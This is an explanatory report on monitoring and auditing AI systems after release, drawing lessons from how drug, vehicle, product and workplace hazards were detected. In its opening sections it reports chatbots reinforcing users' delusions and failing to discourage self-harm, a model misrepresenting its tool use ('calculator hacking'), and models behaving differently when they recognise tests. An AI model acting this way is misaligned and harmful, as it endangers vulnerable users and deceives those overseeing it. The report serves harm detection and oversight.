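# Monitoring and auditing AI systems after release to detect new harms early

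## What it means to monitor and audit an AI system in use

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it. An audit is a bounded examination of such a system, or of the monitoring itself, against stated criteria, and it ends in a finding. Both are needed because of a common sequence of events. A developer builds a generative model, which produces text, images, sound, code or actions in response to instructions, and the model passes its tests. A deployer, which may be the same company, then puts the model into a product that millions of people use, and some of them are harmed in a way that no test covered.

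"Delusional spirals" are a recent case. In a long conversation, a chatbot affirms a user's false belief, the user builds on the affirmation, and the two reinforce each other. Journalists documented such episodes, some of which preceded psychiatric hospitalisation, suicide or violence. Lawsuits followed, and 42 US states demanded that AI companies guard against "delusional outputs". Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) point out in *DelusionEval* that evaluations of chatbots in mental health mostly score single pieces of advice and generic responses to a crisis. Such evaluations miss a pattern that builds over hundreds of messages. Their test draws on the transcripts of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, so it could only be built after the harm had occurred.

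### Monitoring, auditing and the terms they share

A novel harm is one that nobody had defined or set up a way to measure before the system's release. To count it, someone must first write a case definition, which is a rule for what qualifies as one instance. Moore and colleagues use 16 such rules, including one for the chatbot endorsing a delusion and one for it attributing grand significance to the user's ideas. A second model grades how well each reply fits a rule on a scale from 0 to 10, and a cutoff converts the grade to a yes or a no. These labels matched human annotation 77.9% of the time, so any rate computed from them includes a fair amount of labelling error.

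Estimating how often a harm occurs also requires a denominator. This is exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, which here might mean the number of long conversations with people in a fragile state. Eighteen transcripts show that the behaviour occurs but not how often, because they come from people who reported harm and nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be unrecoverable unless someone collected it from the start of deployment.

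A signal is a pattern in reports or measurements that suggests a harm and warrants investigation but does not yet prove a cause. Examples include a jump in a measured rate and a sharp rise in complaints within days of a change, as happened after OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Participants in US government workshops in 2025 raised the difference between an audit and monitoring as an open question. The clearest difference is that an audit needs criteria set in advance. The international standards definition, which the EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces, describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for determining how far an object fulfils the audit criteria. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that an AI auditor therefore needs a predefined baseline, whether a technical specification, a law or a voluntary principle. Monitoring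 can start without a baseline, since someone can collect complaints and read conversations before knowing what they will show.

An auditor who works through a list of known harms will miss a new one, but can still check whether the company's monitoring would detect it, for instance whether anyone counts exposure or reads the complaints. Monitoring also needs to be audited because a company that measures its own product has reasons to find little harm.

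### Why tests before release miss harms

Test suites mostly contain the failures someone thought of. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a web search, a habit OpenAI had not tracked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe this "calculator hacking" and a method that, in retrospect, would have caught it. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the results for misbehaviour.

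The method improves on invented prompts and could reveal, before release, some harms that now surface only in use. But its forecasts can be too low. For the later GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate in use was 35.2. The method can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, but a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily.

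Testers also favour difficult or adversarial prompts, which help them find weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often ordinary people will meet those weaknesses. Test questions also differ from the way ordinary people use a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British participants medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and participants who were not assigned a chatbot did better. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

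Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures well. The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may get more information from their users, but developers would have to test them with people to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem the "evaluation gap". It cites a related result that tuning models to sound warm raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

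Even a well-chosen prompt may get a different answer the second time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature (a setting for how random the output is). For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the response's label changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Some of these changes came from noise in the model that did the labelling, and larger models may be steadier. Still, most safety benchmarks run each prompt only once. Two participants in the medical trial described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one model reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

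Conversation length is a further gap, and probably the most serious one for delusional spirals. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the test exchange, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Their main test stops at 20 messages because reviewers had to remove personal details by hand, which was infeasible for longer transcripts, and because longer tests cost more to run. Anyone testing at realistic length will face both obstacles.

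What people ask of a model also changes after testing, because of new tools, world events and even the seasons. In the OpenAI data that Williams and colleagues analysed, the frequency of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models in that period, however, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Models also often recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which casts doubt on good results in particular.

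### What practitioners find hard

The broadest survey of monitoring so far is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4. For the report, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

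They divide monitoring into six kinds. *Functionality* monitoring measures whether the system still works as intended, and *operational* monitoring measures whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. *Human factors* monitoring covers the interaction between people and the system, including the quality and transparency of its outputs. *Security* monitoring checks for exposure to attack and misuse, and *compliance* monitoring checks for departures from laws and standards. *Large-scale impacts* monitoring covers properties of the system that have wide downstream effects.

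Delusional spirals would fall mainly under human factors. The survey found that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature, and raised the widest range of unsolved problems. Researchers know too little about feedback loops between people and models. Companies don't know enough about who their users are, which matters if some are children, and pop-up requests for feedback reach mainly users who are already unhappy.

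Other gaps run across all six kinds:

- There are no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and incident databases each apply their own criteria.
- Developers and deployers share little information. They have few incentives to report incidents, and some have reasons to withhold them.
- Monitoring costs money and qualified staff, and close monitoring may intrude on users' privacy.

Functionality monitoring is also difficult because the labelled examples of correct behaviour needed to check a live system are often late, expensive or missing. Open-weight models make large-scale impacts harder to track because anyone can download and run them. One participant described these models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

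This evidence shows what practitioners struggle with but gives little indication of how common or serious each problem is. The organisers worked from notes. The literature they read ends in June 2025, so some of the problems may have eased since then.

Rao and colleagues cover only the measurement of a system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI through the economy to keep the subject tractable. That is reasonable, but monitoring with this scope can miss new harms. They also quote a worry from the literature about harm that is spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". A slight loss of skill among students who rely on a chatbot would be an example. No single conversation would look wrong, and the loss might appear only in national exam results, which monitoring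 of the system alone would not include.

### From harm to action

Several things have to happen between the first injury and a remedy. The harm has to leave a trace, such as a conversation in the usage records (the stored conversations, tool calls and account data from real use), a hospital note or a worried message to a relative. Somebody has to collect that trace. It becomes a signal when, together with other traces, it stands out from the usual complaints and odd conversations. Somebody then investigates whether the system contributed to the harm. Finally, somebody with the power to do so changes the system, warns its users or withdraws it.

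Each step involves a wait. Detection delay is the time from the start of the harm until someone able to act recognises it, and so it is a sum:

detection delay = wait for a trace + wait for collection + wait for a signal + wait for the investigation's finding

Even after a harm is recognized, it continues until someone acts. Suppose a product with 50 million weekly users injures one in a million of them each week, or 50 people. If the delays before recognition add up to 20 weeks, the product injures 1,000 people before anyone able to act knows about it. Halving a two-week investigation would spare 50 of them. Getting complaints in after one week instead of twelve would spare 550. If nobody ever collects the evidence that the harm leaves, the number of injuries keeps growing, however good the analysts are.

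One way to shorten the first wait is to look for risky behaviour in the model's replies instead of waiting for injuries. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes this for psychological harm, arguing that studies of outcomes arrive only after harm has accumulated. The drawback is that risky behaviour is a less direct measure of harm. A detector can reliably measure the behaviours on a list, but the list may be incomplete.

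The whole chain can run quickly under favourable conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model that works unattended for long periods, saw failures that its tests had missed, and paused access. The company used those failures to build new tests and safeguards before restoring limited access. The developer, deployer and users all belonged to one company, use was small-scale and closely watched, and the people who saw the problem could stop it. A public release usually lacks most of these conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that detection without the authority to intervene may leave a hazard in place, and participants in the NIST workshops said the plan for responding to an anomaly was often unclear.

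### Who can see what

In public use, different parties hold the traces of a harm. The division below is typical, though contracts and laws shift it.

| | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Conversations and tool calls on its own service; its own test results | What happened to the user afterwards; much of the use inside other companies' products |
| Deployer | How customers or staff use the product; their complaints; some outcomes | How the model was trained and tested; the same fault at other deployers |
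| User | Their own conversations and the effects on their own life | Whether others have had the same experience |
| Authority | Reports, complaints and public statistics | Usage records and exposure, unless a law or agreement opens them |

In health care, for example, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and stability, and adopting organisations to track safety and patterns of use. It warns that storing the data separately may prevent the two sets of findings from being combined. When an open-weight model is downloaded, the developer can track almost nothing.

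When a chatbot user dies by suicide, different parties may hold different parts of the evidence. The developer may have the conversation but not know of the death, while the family may never have seen the conversation. A health authority can count suicides but doesn't know how many people talked to the chatbot in distress and came through safely, so it cannot calculate a rate. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should connect information on how companies integrate models, how people use the applications, and what incidents and impacts follow. Some of the obstacles are legal. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and its privacy commitments to business customers may forbid sharing the rest.

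## How hazards in medicines, products and vehicles are found after sale

Regulators of medicines, consumer products and vehicles have long worked with scattered evidence. A paediatrician sees one sick infant and an insurer pays for one crash, and neither can tell whether others have had the same problem. The United States has built several channels to collect this evidence. Officials have used them to catch some hazards within months, but have missed others for a decade.

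### How evidence reaches a regulator

The simplest way to find hazards is through voluntary reports. Doctors, patients and parents can report an illness after a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run together. Manufacturers must report any adverse event they hear of. Nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the illness, so unexpected harms can come to light. But most harms never reach such a system. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that voluntary systems miss more than 90% of serious reactions to drugs.

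Companies that sell consumer products have a stricter duty. Under the U.S. Code, manufacturers, distributors and retailers must "immediately inform" the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This means within 24 hours of obtaining the information, according to the CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, though a company that is truly uncertain may take a reasonable time to investigate. CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report". Lawsuits can also trigger a report once at least three concern the same model, according to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*.

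The CPSC also counts injuries that no company has reported. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) draws on emergency department records from a sample of about 100 hospitals. Coders note the injury and the product involved. Because the hospitals form a probability sample, each recorded case represents a known number of cases across the country, so statisticians can estimate a national total. The method depends on someone mentioning the product at the hospital.

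For medicines, the FDA can search health records through its Sentinel system. Insurers and health systems hold their records in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same query, and each returns summary results without sending patients' files. Analysts can then compare how often an illness occurs in people who took a drug and in people who did not. Voluntary reports don't allow that comparison because people who took the drug and stayed well don't file reports.

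The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) requires carmakers to send the agency early-warning data every quarter. They submit counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, along with details of each claim of death or injury. They also report how many vehicles they have produced, so NHTSA can calculate rates. If a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must notify the agency and the owners and offer a remedy. If the manufacturer disputes that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall.

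### RotaShield: suspended after 15 reports

RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in young children. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which one segment of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published that month, reports that imaging confirmed all 15 cases and that 12 of the infants fell ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery to free the bowel, one had 18 centimetres of bowel removed, and all recovered.

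Officials knew to look for intussusception before the first report arrived. In trials before licensing, it had occurred in five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 controls. That difference could easily have been chance, but the package insert listed the condition and the CDC's advisers asked for surveillance.

They also knew roughly how many doses doctors had given, and could work out how many cases to expect if the vaccine were harmless. Hospital records from New York gave a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. About 1.5 million doses, each followed by one week of observation, come to some 28,800 infant-years:

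28,800 × 51 / 100,000 ≈ 15 expected cases

VAERS had only 11 cases that fitted this calculation, too few to cause alarm if reporting was complete. The CDC was concerned because it knew that many cases go unreported, so it turned to two active searches. Researchers checked hospital diagnoses and barium enema records at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California and found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, against 45 in infants who had never had the vaccine. Only one case fell within that week, so the estimate was extremely uncertain. In Minnesota, where three cases fell within a week of a dose, the rate was 292. At that rate, 1.5 million doses would have led to about 84 cases within a week of vaccination, which suggests that VAERS had received roughly one in eight.

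On 16 July 1999, the CDC recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine, as it recounts in *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. It acknowledged that the evidence was not conclusive. But three sources were consistent, more data would arrive within months, and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do American infants little harm. The decision would have been much harder in countries where rotavirus killed many children. The virus caused an estimated 600,000 deaths a year worldwide, compared with 20 in the United States.

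Larger investigations later estimated the risk at one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, according to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. At that rate, the original trials would have had only one or two extra cases among vaccinated infants.

### Rofecoxib: five years on sale

More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) while it was on the market from May 1999 to September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are both common in older people. The patients who had them in Moslemzadeh and colleagues' study were 74 years old on average. A doctor treating a heart attack in a 74-year-old has little reason to suspect a painkiller, so voluntary reporting is a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

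The first strong evidence that the painkiller rofecoxib could cause heart attacks came from a trial. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the chronology. In June 2000, 13 months after rofecoxib's launch, the FDA received results showing heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The prevailing explanation for the difference was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label gained a warning in April 2002, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a second trial compared it with a placebo.

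Several researchers have since asked how soon health records could have revealed a drug's harms. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) reports a test on historical data from nine US health plans. The researchers replayed the data as though it were arriving in real time and checked it repeatedly, using a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks. They tested five pairs of a drug and a known harm, and two control pairs with no known link. The controls produced no signal. Four of the five known harms produced one after 13 to 39 months, compared with the 64 months that rofecoxib was on sale.

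Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two study designs on British general practice records. The first matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not, and checked who was taking the drug at the time. It gave a statistically significant result after three years. The second compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before the event with their use in earlier periods. It gave a signal after two years, with almost four times the risk.

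The two-year result is probably inflated. Use of a new drug is rising, so any patient is more likely to be taking it in the latest three months than in an earlier three, whether or not it does harm. Over the whole period, the same design gave a lower estimate, of less than double the risk. The three-year result is more reliable, but it would not have been available until May 2002, a month after the label warning. In both studies, the researchers knew in advance which drug and illness to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have had to run the same tests on hundreds of combinations of drug and illness, then decide which signals were real.

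Even so, an analysis of records could have helped when the case stalled. Officials had a signal in June 2000 and an innocent explanation for it. A comparison that didn't involve naproxen would have tested that explanation years before the placebo trial did. Moslemzadeh and colleagues calculate that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. This figure is also probably too high, because it applies the excess risk from a long trial to everyone who ever took the drug, although in their own data the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use.

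### Firestone: an insurer's e-mail

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in September 2000, Congress wanted to know why nobody had acted sooner on Firestone tyres that were losing their treads. Most of the resulting deaths had occurred in Ford Explorers, which tended to roll over when a tyre failed. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety told the hearing that drivers rarely complain about tyres, and that those who do seldom give the identification number, which is on the inner sidewall.

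Sam Boyden analysed claims at State Farm, which insured about one in five American cars and tried to recover its costs from the manufacturer when a product had caused a crash. On 22 July 1998, Boyden e-mailed NHTSA about 21 reports of failed Firestone tyres, 14 of them on Explorers. If State Farm's customers were typical, there were about 100 cases nationwide, and probably more, because local offices chose which claims to pass on. NHTSA did not follow up. Boyden raised the tyres again by telephone in the summer and December of 1999. In April 2000, after a Houston television station had covered the failures, an investigator asked for an update from Boyden, who by then had 70 reports. NHTSA opened an investigation on 2 May.

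Firestone had better evidence than State Farm. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed to company documents showing a large jump in tread-separation claims in 1997 and 1998. But Firestone officials told the press that the claims were in financial records the company's engineers did not routinely read (Los Angeles Times, 2000). Ford analysed those records in July 2000 and found the trend, and Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres the next month. At the House hearing, Ditlow put the known toll at 88 deaths. By October 2001 it had passed 200.

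Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which created the early-warning reports. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) shows why manufacturers' data was needed. NHTSA's database held fewer than 10% of the complaints that consumers made to manufacturers. For one transmission fault, the manufacturer had 1,411 complaints and NHTSA had 32. The act required nothing from insurers, although it was an insurer's analyst who had warned the agency.

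### The General Motors ignition switch

The next large failure happened while the early-warning reports were in place. In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other General Motors (GM) cars, a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. More than 110 people had died.

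The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) that NHTSA had received evidence of the fault since 2003. Over 11 years the agency received 9,266 complaints about the affected cars, and GM sent it about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of death or injury. Some described the fault precisely, such as a September 2003 complaint from a Saturn driver that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed that complaint under headlight switches. GM filed one employee's account of the fault under "Engine and Engine Cooling", another's under "Electrical" and a service bulletin about it under "Steering". A modern car has more than 15,000 components and the regulations provided 24 codes, so reports of one fault could easily be split among several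 categories, with too few in any of them to stand out.

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash in a Cobalt saw that the ignition had been in the "accessory" position when the car hit the trees. The trooper found five complaints on NHTSA's own website about Cobalt ignitions turning off, and concluded that this was probably why the air bags had not deployed. GM sent the trooper's report to NHTSA in June. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation.

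That September, an NHTSA screener proposed an investigation into the air bags, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel turned it down in November. Its members believed the air bags had failed to open because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An investigator had also compared complaint rates and found the Cobalt and Ion similar to other models. Air bags are meant to stay closed in many crashes, so complaints about them are common for every car, and a specific fault may not stand out in the total. The panel asked for continued monitoring of the issue, but the screener responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over.

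The auditors found that the office had too few staff for the data it received. In 2014 one employee screened about 330 complaints a day, spending seconds on each, and passed on about 10% for further review. In the year or so before the recall, only 3% of complaints about the affected cars were passed on. The office's statistical tests had no baseline for results without a defect, so staff could not tell a real trend from random variation. After GM switched to a newer file format in 2012, the office's software could not read the company's field reports, and nobody noticed until after the recall.

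NHTSA also relied on what its director of defects investigation called the "honor system" and had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the word "fire", and another omitted about 1,700 claims of death or injury.

### What made detection fast or slow

| Case | Early sign | Suspension, withdrawal or recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
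| RotaShield | November 1998: first of the reported illnesses | July 1999 | 8 months |
| Firestone | July 1998: insurer's e-mail to NHTSA | August 2000 | 25 months |
| Rofecoxib | June 2000: trial results reach the FDA | September 2004 | 51 months |
| Ignition switch | September 2003: driver's complaint to NHTSA | February 2014 | 125 months |

In the three slow cases, the regulator already had useful evidence at the start of the measured delay. Most of the delay came from failing to recognise this evidence as a signal or from explaining the signal away, although four famous cases cannot show how much each cause matters in general. The cases suggest five conditions that favour early detection: a distinctive injury, a known number of users, an independent recorder, a duty to report, and staff who read and understand the reports. Generative models meet some of these conditions but fall well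 short of others.

Intussusception is rare, shows up on imaging and followed the vaccine within days. Most of the serious harms attributed to chatbots are more like rofecoxib's. Psychosis and suicide have many causes, no scan can show that a chatbot contributed, and a doctor who doesn't ask about chatbot use will not record it. Other harms, such as money lost on bad advice, may never reach a doctor, so neither NEISS nor Sentinel would count them. Some faults of generative models, such as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, leave a distinctive trace, but it is in the developer's usage records.

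Exposure is also harder for outsiders to establish. The CDC could calculate an expected number of cases because the manufacturer told the agency how many doses it had shipped. AI developers publish very little information of this kind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers in which the average score for transparency about downstream impact was 15%, the lowest of any area. The report suggests that companies that host models for download or use could publish periodic figures, which would also cover open-weight models that their developers can't track. Even with a count of users, someone would have to use the conversations themselves to estimate the exposure relevant to a harm like delusional spirals.

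Investigators also need to identify which version of a product caused the harm. Rofecoxib was the same molecule for all 64 months it was on sale, but a hosted chatbot may change many times in that period, sometimes without notice, and its users often cannot tell which version answered them. Suppose that a faulty version handles 5% of conversations and triples the rate of some harm. Across all versions together, the rate rises by only 10%, which is easy to miss. Analysts who separate the versions can see the tripling, but they have fewer cases and less time in which to detect it. At a minimum, every stored conversation and complaint needs a version label and a date, or investigators will face the same difficulty they had with tyre complaints that lacked an identification number.

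Frequent changes also help, because an abrupt update allows a quick comparison of before and after, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. A developer can then fix the problem quickly by restoring the previous version for everyone at once, whereas Firestone had to replace millions of tyres one car at a time. This does not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Independent record-keeping mattered in both vehicle cases. State Farm had a financial reason to study Firestone's tire failures and no reason to protect the company's reputation, and the trooper wanted to explain a crash. With a chatbot, the company whose product is under suspicion usually holds the fullest record. Sentinel is one possible model. Developers could keep their usage records, run a regulator's query on them and return only counts, which would reduce the privacy problem but not solve it. The records would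 need a common format, and someone would have to check that the counts were right.

GM's reports show that a duty to report achieves little if the categories are poor and nobody checks the submissions. New laws in California and the European Union create some duties to report AI incidents, and these could have the same problems. Before the term "delusional spiral" existed, a company might have filed one case under self-harm, another under misinformation and a third under customer dissatisfaction. Keeping a free-text account of each incident alongside its category code would let someone regroup the cases later.

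Reading the reports has become the easiest condition to meet. Language models can now go through every complaint and group similar ones regardless of how someone filed them, which one screener with 330 complaints a day could not do. They would probably have linked the reports of the knee, the key ring and the stalled engine. But the two employees who missed the cause in 2007 already had the trooper's explanation, and the panel misunderstood when air bags are supposed to open. Investigating AI harms will likewise require people who know how the product works and have the authority to pursue a suspicion before they can prove it.

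### The California case for adverse event reporting

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments set up an adverse event reporting system for AI. Their main argument is that such a system can reveal harms that nobody has listed in advance, because a regulator can define a reportable event by its outcome, such as damage to life, property or finances, without specifying the cause. They say reports would also reveal faults that several companies share, help government and industry warn each other quickly, and encourage companies to fix problems early. They expect limited costs because companies only have to report when something goes wrong and the government does not have to monitor them continuously.

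One proposal for AI combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Agencies with relevant expertise would receive the reports and could often act on them using their existing powers. Confidentiality or legal protection might encourage more reports, as in aviation, where NASA collects confidential accounts of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration.

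The vehicle cases support the argument for collecting manufacturers' data but cast doubt on the claim that this is cheap. NHTSA's system was cheap for the reason Bommasani and colleagues give, because it relied on manufacturers to submit reports, but with one initial screener it missed the ignition switch defect. Bommasani and colleagues do warn that agencies need staff to review the reports, and they cite an official estimate that administering mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They also note that compliance with mandatory reporting can be low, as with vaccine reactions.

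Novel harms pose a more basic difficulty. Bommasani and colleagues want reporting criteria broad enough to include unforeseen risks, but they advise starting with a narrowly defined set of harms so that important reports do not get lost among trivial ones. Agencies would then review the reports regularly and widen the criteria. However, reports collected under narrow criteria contain little evidence of the harms those criteria leave out. The mixed design could avoid this problem if only the mandatory part is narrow and users can describe any harm in their own words. The review would then have to concentrate on the users' reports that fit no category.

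They propose that a developer who tests a model sufficiently before release, and publishes a summary, might be exempt from mandatory reporting. This would reward testing, but it could weaken the system by removing reports about the harms that the tests had failed to find. RotaShield's manufacturer had run trials on more than 10,000 infants. It still had to forward reports of illness, and nobody would have known the size of the risk without surveillance after licensing. A lighter reporting duty for well-understood problems would be easier to defend than an exemption.

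Even a well-run reporting system would be better at finding harms like RotaShield's than harms like rofecoxib's. People report an illness when it is unusual and closely follows the use of a product. If a chatbot made depression slightly more common among millions of users, few of them would connect the two, and reports might barely change. Bommasani and colleagues say that reporting should complement randomised trials and large-scale studies. Detecting a harm of that kind would depend mainly on those studies, which would need data on chatbot use and health for the same people.

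## How workplace safety finds hazards, and what AI monitoring can borrow

Workers in a factory share a building and an employer, so they can compare symptoms, while people who take the same drug or drive the same car rarely know one another. US workplace law builds on this. Employers must log injuries and report the worst ones within hours, workers can call for an inspection, and government scientists investigate unexplained illnesses. Some people who use generative models also share a workplace, such as nurses whose hospital has them check AI-written notes. But most people who talk to a chatbot do so alone, with no employer to keep a log and no site for an inspector to visit.

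### What employers must record and report

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers with more than ten workers to keep a log of injuries and illnesses, except in certain low-risk industries. Employers must log each new work-related case that leads to death, time off, lighter duties, loss of consciousness or treatment beyond first aid, or that a clinician diagnoses as a significant injury or illness. They must also post a yearly summary at the workplace, keep the records for five years, and give copies to current and former employees who ask.

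This case definition suits unforeseen harms because it depends mainly on the outcome, so the employer doesn't need a category for the cause. It also requires only that work contributed to the injury, which avoids some arguments about whether work was the main cause.

*Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires employers to tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours of learning of it, and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. An admission counts only if it comes within 24 hours of the incident, and a death only if it comes within 30 days. These limits suit falls and crushed hands, but a disease that develops over months will rarely trigger a report.

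The rules are also poorly suited to psychological harm. A mental illness counts as work-related only if the worker volunteers a clinician's opinion that it is, and a visit purely for counselling does not count as medical treatment. A moderator who reads violent text all day to help filter a model's output could be ill for months without appearing in the log.

A hospital, school or call centre that deploys a generative model could keep a similar log. Staff might record incidents that the model's output may have contributed to, such as a patient receiving a wrong dose or a pupil needing help after a conversation. Nobody would keep such a log for people who use chatbots at home.

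### How much the logs miss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases an annual survey on the logs. Private employers recorded 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in 2025, the lowest count in a series going back to 2003. Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, cites outside estimates that the survey misses between 20% and 70% of cases, most often conditions less obviously due to work, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. A direct check in Washington State, reported in the Bureau's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*, found that the survey had captured about 70% of the compensation claims that belonged in it.

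Employers also fail to report many severe injuries. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018) cited a former head of OSHA who thought that perhaps half or more went unreported. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, tested this in Michigan, where hospitals send the state their own reports of work injuries. The researchers matched these with employers' reports for 2016 to 2018 by name, company, date and injury. Employers had reported 1,260 workers and hospitals 2,238, with 611 on both lists. Of the 2,887 different workers, employers had reported 43.6%.

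The true share is probably lower, because some injured workers will have been on neither list. The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many. Employers reported 611 of the 2,238 workers whom the hospitals knew about, or 27%. If they reported the same share of everyone else, the total is:

1,260 × 2,238 / 611 ≈ 4,600 injured workers

The Michigan researchers' estimate assumes that appearing on one list makes a worker no more or less likely to appear on the other. If some injuries are easier for both employers and hospitals to identify as work-related, the true total is higher than the estimate. Any matches the researchers missed would have made the estimate too high. The same method could help estimate AI harms if, for example, a developer and a group of clinics each kept a list of users in crisis. Matching those lists would be harder, though, because the Michigan researchers had names,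 and a chatbot account may have only an email address that no clinic has on file.

Late or missing reports could leave hazards in place. Inspectors visited 465 of the Michigan workplaces, typically one to five months after the injury, and found that 246 employers had still not corrected the hazard.

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies and found that between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to management or claimed compensation for it. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of injury, from needlesticks to back pain. Workers said they feared the consequences, found reporting too much effort, didn't know how to do it, or regarded the injury as part of the job. Workers whose employers make them use an AI assistant have similar reasons not to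 report its mistakes, particularly if they passed one on without checking.

Between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59% of establishments failed to send OSHA their required yearly reports, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). OSHA could not tell which establishments had to file, so it couldn't remind them or effectively penalise them. An AI regulator without a register of deployers would have the same problem.

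### Whether inspections reduce injuries

A worker who suspects a serious hazard can ask OSHA for an inspection and have the agency withhold their name from the employer. Inspectors also respond to employers' reports and doctors' referrals, and they plan visits to high-risk industries.

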